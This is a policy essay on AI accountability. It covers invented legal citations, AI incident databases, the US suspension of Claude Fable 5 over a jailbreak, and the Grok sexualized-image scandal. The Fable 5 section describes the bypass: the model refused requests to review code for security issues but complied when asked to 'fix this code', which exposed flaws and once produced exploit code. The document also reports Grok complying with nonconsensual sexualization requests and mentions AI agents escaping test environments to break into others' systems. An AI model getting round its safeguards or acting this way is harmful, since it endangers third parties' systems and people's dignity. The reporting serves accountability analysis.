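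Software can already catch the crudest error, a citation to a case that doesn't exist, by looking up each citation in a database of court decisions. The nonprofit Free Law Project offers free tools for checking citations against real court records (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson) describes a test in which a version of GPT-5 that could search legal databases caught every citation to a nonexistent case. It was worse at finding wrong page numbers, and its overall scores in the full study imply that more than half of its warnings were false alarms.

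Liu and colleagues want vendors to build such checks into their free products. A check would cost the vendor money but hardly make the product less useful, since nobody wants a fake case. However, the vendor bears little of the loss from invented citations, because most of the people affected use a free product and courts fine the filers. Weak incentives therefore explain more of why invented citations persist than the lack of a remedy does. The balance is less clear for hallucination in general, because most false statements can't be checked against an official index.

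### Databases of AI incidents

Charlotin's list covers one kind of error. Other people have tried to record AI failures of every kind, hoping developers would learn from them. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) introduced the AI Incident Database (AIID), modeled on the shared accident records that have helped make flying safer. But aviation also has investigators who examine the wreckage and regulators who can ground every aircraft of the same type, while the AIID's editors have no power to inspect a failed AI system or withdraw it from use.

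The AIID began with support from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include large technology companies. Another nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs it. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), written partly by people from the Collaborative, counted more than 750 incidents in the database. Stanford's AI Index reported that 233 of the database's incidents took place in 2024, 56 percent more than in 2023.

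*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) names two other widely used collections of AI incidents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), funded by its member governments, runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in news articles. AIAAIC, an independent project that relies on volunteers, listed 1,009 incidents and 411 broader issues in September 2024, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025). The collections' totals are not comparable because each organization defines an incident differently.

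All three depend heavily on the news. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), an incident is recorded only if someone recognizes that AI caused the harm, someone reports it, the database picks up the report, and the incident fits the database's definition. If half of all incidents are recognized, a fifth of those are reported, half of those are picked up, and four fifths of those fit the definition, the database records 40 of every 1,000 incidents. If growing interest among journalists then doubles the share reported, the database gains 40 more entries without any increase in harm.

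An American chatbot that says something shocking is more likely to be recorded in the AI Incident Database (AIID) than a quiet error in a language other than English. In one count of the AIID, Tesla and Facebook each accounted for about 6 percent of incidents, more than most other companies (*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025)). Both are famous and have very many users, so this doesn't show that their systems are unusually dangerous. The records also depend on individual volunteers, and *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that one energetic person often submits many of the reports on a single incident.

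The records also contain little information about repairs. Charlotin's database has columns for the court, the party, the tool and the penalty, but none for whether the vendor changed the product. The AIID can include a company's public response, but a statement of regret doesn't prove that the flaw was fixed. A reader who wants to know whether a flaw is gone has to wait and see if it recurs.

*From Incidents to Insights* examined companies' responses to 962 AIID incidents. It found that having an identifiable company to blame did not reliably lead to accountability, and that the response depended on who had built the system, who was harmed and how badly. It conceded that the AIID had fallen short of its original aim of preventing repeated failures, but argued that it was still valuable as a record of how institutions react. Researchers also use it to check other claims, as Piao and colleagues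 did with vendors' reporting policies. These benefits are much smaller than those of an aviation regulator's records. Some governments now require companies to report serious incidents themselves, which avoids relying on journalists.

### More errors or more use

A rising count can mean that more people are using AI, even if each use has become safer. For invented citations, the number recorded depends on four things:

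recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share with invented citations × share that courts notice × share that reach the database

If the number of AI-assisted filings doubles and the share with invented citations falls by a third, the count still rises by a third.

AI use in court filings has grown. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* found signs of AI-assisted drafting in more than a third of the complaints it examined from Santa Clara County in 2026, up from almost none in 2022. The exact share is doubtful, because one detector flagged 10 to 98 percent of the same complaints, depending on its settings. More people are also suing without a lawyer. *Pro Se Automation* reports that their share of federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases, rose from about 11 percent to 16.8 percent in fiscal year 2025.

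The problem is tiny relative to all litigation. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* estimated one recorded hallucination for every 41,000 American court cases filed since the start of 2023. Clio sells software to lawyers, and its estimate understates how often AI use leads to fake citations, since most of those cases involved no AI and courts surely missed some fakes. But Charlotin has also said he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered.

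But growth in use cannot easily explain the whole increase. American entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and lawyers' use of AI is unlikely to have grown fifteenfold in a year. Charlotin began collecting cases in 2025, and judges had learned what to look for, so better detection probably accounts for much of the rest. The free models' higher error rates may also have contributed.

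A better measure would check every citation in a fixed set of documents, whether or not anyone had complained. Yin (2026) did this for science in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, auditing 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The conservative estimate was 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone, and moderators and journals had caught only a fraction of them. Scientific papers seldom have an opponent who benefits from finding a fake citation, which may be why so many got through. A proposal described in Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) could at least improve the courts' own figures by requiring them to report every AI-related penalty to a central office.

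*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compares an index of AI incidents of all kinds with an index of AI use, and its analysis suggests that incidents have grown more slowly than use. It also warns that journalists may lose interest in failures as AI becomes routine, which would produce the same pattern.

Invented citations apparently declined during 2026, which is more encouraging because AI use was still growing. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools. If he is right, vendors have begun to reduce the flaw without a court ordering any of them to pay, perhaps because invented facts annoy the businesses that buy their products.

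Some of the remaining errors are harder to detect. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a Delaware case in which a lawyer learned that quotations in a filing did not exist. He submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. A database lookup would not have caught the problem, because the cases were real. The lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees to use AI. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

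## Claude Fable 5 and Grok: governments make a flaw costly

Courts fine the people who file invented citations, but a government can also threaten the vendor. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models over a jailbreak with no known victims. Five months earlier, several governments had pressured xAI after its chatbot Grok produced a huge number of sexualized images of real people.

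### "Fix this code"

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Their shared underlying model is better than nearly all human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 went only to selected organizations for defensive work, while Fable 5 was for everyone and had classifiers that blocked hacking requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had doubled the number of people working on these safeguards and set the classifiers to refuse many harmless requests as a safety margin.

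Researchers at Amazon soon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, by Katie Moussouris, describes their method. They gave Fable 5 code with known or planted flaws. It refused to "review the code for security issues" but complied when asked to "fix this code." The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the patches. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, points out that a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it. An attacker could therefore use the same request to look for weaknesses. In one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

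*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary. Amazon had no obvious reason to want what followed, since it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic.

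The White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the report, and the agency concluded that users could remove Fable 5's safeguards (*Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude* (2026)). On June 12 officials told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had given no earlier warning and set a 90-minute deadline. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by 10 p.m. Anthropic had taken both models offline.

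### An export without a shipment

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access, even inside the United States. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order did not require Anthropic to shut anything down, but the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models. He relied on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department control exports of emerging technology, a power it had never used, according to an expert cited in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The order was an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a license.

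The legal basis for this is doubtful. American rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's country. But someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer, not the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. On June 23, the company Legion Legaltech sued over the order.

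At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call." He said no other department had needed to approve it (S&P Global (2026)).

### What Anthropic gave to get Fable back

The government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocked harmless coding requests more often, and those requests went to an older model.

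Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. It also agreed to report serious jailbreaks quickly and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman.

The flaw was probably minor. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had a reason to play the problem down, but about 100 security professionals signed a letter that made a similar argument. Most of them had not seen the Amazon report, but Moussouris had seen it at Anthropic's request and thought it described ordinary defensive work.

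She also wrote that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior without making the model worse for defenders. Anthropic found a fix within 18 days, but the extra refusals support her claim that a fix would make the model worse for defenders.

In the earlier cases, vendors left flaws unfixed because they bore too little of the harm. Here the pressure to fix the flaw may have been too strong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the jailbreak would do $2 million of harm in total and that the stricter classifier would cost programmers $10 million in lost work. The fix would then cost more than the harm, so even a vendor that had to pay for all the harm should leave the flaw alone. But a vendor losing $10 million a day to the suspension will accept the fix to get its model back two days sooner.

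### A channel for cyber jailbreaks and a scale to grade them

On the day the government lifted the controls, Anthropic announced the unpaid channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks. Anyone can use it through HackerOne without signing an NDA. People who find a jailbreak may publish it once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and they may warn other vendors whose models have the same flaw.

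Anthropic also published a draft scale for grading cyber jailbreaks, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic adds up scores on four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- For how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work?
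- How little effort does it take to turn the method into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker get hold of the method?

If the answer to the first question is "no further," the grading stops at 0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum. Graders may go above it, for instance if the vendor has no quick way to block the method, but not below it.

If Anthropic's tests of the other models were right, the jailbreak that led to the suspension would score 0. An agreed scale might therefore have prevented the suspension, but only if officials had trusted the tests.

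The first question makes the grade depend on what other tools can do. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before anyone else would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects it. This is sensible for one old bug but less reassuring when all the leading models improve together, because each vendor can then cite its competitors' models to justify a low grade for a jailbreak that would have looked alarming a year earlier.

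### Whether pressure or danger opened the channel

Anthropic's program for chemical and biological jailbreaks stayed closed, under the secrecy terms described earlier. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the difference comes from outside pressure, not the severity of the risk. After the suspension, Anthropic badly needed to show that it handled cyber jailbreaks well, but nobody had pressured it similarly over biology.

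The timing supports them. In 2024 Anthropic ran one invitation-only bounty for universal jailbreaks in both areas, so it had once treated cyber jailbreaks as secret too. By the summer of 2026 they were no less dangerous, and if anything Fable 5's greater skill had made them more so. A drop in danger therefore can't explain why the cyber channel opened when it did.

Differences between cybersecurity and biology can help explain why the biology program stayed closed. When someone publishes a way to find software flaws, defenders can use it to find and patch them. A published route to a biological weapon helps defenders much less. Security researchers also expect to publish the flaws they find, and biology has no such tradition. Anthropic's ordinary security bounty already supported researchers' right to publish, so a cyber channel could copy its rules.

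Anthropic might have opened a channel that summer anyway, because Fable 5 was its first public model with such strong hacking skills. OpenAI, whose public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, offers a rough comparison. In June the government asked it to delay the full launch of GPT-5.6. As of August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave knew of no open channel at OpenAI like Anthropic's. Mild pressure was evidently not enough to make OpenAI open one, although the company had no suspended product to restore.

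Pressure probably explains when Anthropic opened a channel, and danger helps explain which kind of jailbreak the channel covered. A government scare over a biological jailbreak would test these explanations better. If Anthropic still kept its biological jailbreak program secret, danger would be the stronger explanation.

### Grok's images of real people

Grok is part of the social network X, which xAI owned. In late December 2025, X added a button that let users edit any photo on the site with Grok. Users asked it to put women, and sometimes children, into bikinis or transparent clothing. Grok often posted the results in public replies, where the person in the photo could see them.

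Both the public and xAI had prior warning of the flaw. In May 2025 the technology site 404 Media reported that Grok would undress women in photos on request. In August a journalist at The Verge asked Grok's new video tool for Taylor Swift at a music festival, chose the "spicy" setting and got a video of Swift topless. That month consumer groups asked American regulators to investigate.

Three outside estimates give an idea of the scale. The last column is a simple division.

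| Who counted | Period | Sexualized images | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher | 24 hours, January 5–6 | 6,700 an hour | 161,000 |
| The New York Times | 9 days from December 31 | 1.8 million | 200,000 |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) | 11 days from December 29 | 3.0 million | 273,000 |

The CCDH, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images Grok had posted. About 65 percent of the sample showed people in a sexualized way, and the group applied that share to the total. It used the same method to estimate that 23,000 images showed children. That estimate is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could move it by 20 percent either way.

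Most of the disagreement probably comes from definitions. The CCDH counted swimwear and underwear, and the Times counted only images of women. The CCDH also did not examine users' requests, so its total includes some pictures that people made of themselves or of no real person. X sued the group in 2023 over its earlier research, which is a reason to check its figures against other estimates. Even the lowest estimate is more than a million images a week.

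### Two restrictions and what they left open

On January 9, X stopped free users from requesting images through Grok's public account, but they could still make images in Grok's separate app. On January 14, X said it would stop everyone, including paying subscribers, from using that account to edit photos to show real people in revealing clothing. It also promised to block such images in countries where they are illegal.

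By then several governments had acted. On January 8, the European Commission had ordered X to keep all its documents about Grok. Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, and Malaysia followed a day later. On January 12, the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation that could lead to a fine of 10 percent of worldwide revenue. California's attorney general announced an investigation on the day of the second restriction. The Commission opened formal proceedings on January 26, and French police searched X's Paris offices in February.

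Reuters then tested whether the restrictions worked. Nine reporters uploaded photos of themselves and one another and asked the Grok chatbot to sexualize them, often telling it that the person in the photo had not agreed. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82 percent) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67 percent) in late January, but with so few requests the drop could easily be due to chance. Competing chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same kind of request, so a remedy existed.

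Grok's public account, however, had stopped producing the images in such large numbers. xAI had fixed the problem where anyone could count the images, but left much of it unfixed in private use. Similarly, the face-analysis companies corrected the labels that auditors measured but not the age estimates.

Malaysia and Indonesia lifted their blocks within about three weeks, after X gave them assurances. In March an Amsterdam court ordered xAI to stop Grok from making nude images of people in the Netherlands without their consent, or pay €100,000 a day.

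### How fast each company moved

| | Claude Fable 5 | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Known harm | None | Over a million images a week |
| Most immediate threat | Criminal penalties from the first day | Blocks in a few countries, and fines after long investigations |
| First response | Withdrawal within five hours | Subscribers only, after about 16 days |
| Main repair | 18 days after the order | About 21 days after the new button |
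| How well it worked | Blocked over 99% of attempts, by Anthropic's own tests | 29 of 43 requests still worked two weeks later |

Each company's response matched the penalty it faced much more closely than the harm from its flaw. Anthropic faced prosecution if it left its models running overnight, while xAI's most likely penalty was a fine at some uncertain date. The Commission opened its first investigation of X in December 2023 but did not fine the company until December 2025, when it imposed €120 million on other grounds.

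The comparison has limits. Withdrawing a model takes hours, but repairing one takes weeks, and the two companies' repairs took about the same time. The companies' attitudes also differed before any government stepped in, since Anthropic had spent months on safeguards while xAI had advertised a "spicy" setting. xAI's restrictions came so close together, amid so much bad publicity, that nobody can tell which government prompted them.

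### Standing rules

The Fable 5 order applied to one company, and most of the action against Grok relied on laws written for social networks. Three newer laws apply generally to developers of the most advanced models.

| Law | What a developer must report | Deadline | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights law | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days for the first report under a voluntary code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
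| California's SB 53 | Injury or death from a stolen or uncontrolled model, catastrophic harm, and some dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar incidents | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's will in January 2027. The European duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines.

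Whether the threat of a fine makes a fix worthwhile depends heavily on the size of the fine. The vendor in the earlier example needed another $2 million of expected loss to justify a fix. If the vendor has $40 billion in turnover, the maximum European fine is $1.2 billion, and a one in 600 chance of paying it adds that $2 million. California's maximum fine for one violation would be too small even if it were certain.

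But these fines punish a company for breaking the rules, for example by hiding an incident, not for having a flaw. A developer can obey California's law by filing a report and changing nothing. The reporting duties also cover few incidents. The Fable 5 jailbreak hurt nobody, so none of the three laws would have required a report. California would not require one for Grok's images either, because it defines catastrophic harm as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Europe might, if the images count as a breach of fundamental rights. The Commission's power to restrict a model is therefore more likely than the reporting duties to get a flaw fixed.

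The Commission may soon use its new powers. Bloomberg reported on December 4, 2026, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and broke into other organizations' systems. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption covers such tests.

### Objections to official pressure

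Officials may misjudge how serious a flaw is. They acted against Fable 5 within a day of Jassy's call, and the government has not published the analysis behind the order. Politics may also have influenced their decisions. Anthropic had quarreled with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, while the Pentagon announced during the Grok scandal that it would put Grok on its networks. Sacks denied that the quarrel affected the order. The NSA had reportedly wanted export controls even before Fable 5 came out, so the jailbreak may have triggered the order without being the main reason for it.

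Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." Such a process would reduce arbitrary decisions but would also be slower, and a government facing a truly dangerous jailbreak might not have weeks to wait.

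A second complaint is that governments act only on scandals. Grok fits this complaint, because the warnings of May and August 2025 led to no comparable action until the images had spread widely on X. Reporting duties could help with harm that nobody films or posts, but they do little about a flaw that outsiders have already described in public and officials have ignored.

The most awkward objection to penalties is that companies may record less to avoid them. Anthropic and OpenAI now face investigation over incidents they disclosed themselves. Suppose a company expects each report to carry a 20 percent chance of a $10 million investigation, for an average cost of $2 million. If hiding the incident carries a 30 percent chance of a $1 million fine, the company saves an average of $1.7 million by staying quiet. But if the possible fine is $1.2 billion, even a 1 percent chance of discovery raises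 the average cost of hiding the incident to $12 million, six times the cost of reporting it.

Large fines do not help if a developer never looks for incidents, and a duty to report each incident within 15 days of discovering it gives the developer some reason not to look. Fear of lawsuits may similarly discourage vendors from reading jailbreak reports. California's law tries to reduce this disincentive by keeping incident reports out of public records and protecting employees who warn the authorities. The state's emergency office will publish its first anonymized summary of the reports in 2027.
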